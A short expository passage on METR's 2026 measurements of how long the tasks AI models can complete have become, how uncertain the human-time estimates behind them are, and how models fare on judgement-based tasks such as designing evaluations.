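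Arguments that rely on models' limited capabilities may not hold for long. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For the best public models, that length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours. It doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year.

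The length of the tasks that models can complete is also becoming harder to measure, because METR needs people to attempt the same tasks. Nobody succeeds at some of them, so METR has to estimate how long a person would have taken. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with different assumptions about these human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a model at 27 hours, the range would be about 12 to 62 hours. An error of that size in one direction equals about four months of progress at the current pace.

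METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but for now its staff have to design the tests themselves and decide, without an answer key, which of a model's proposed tests are good.
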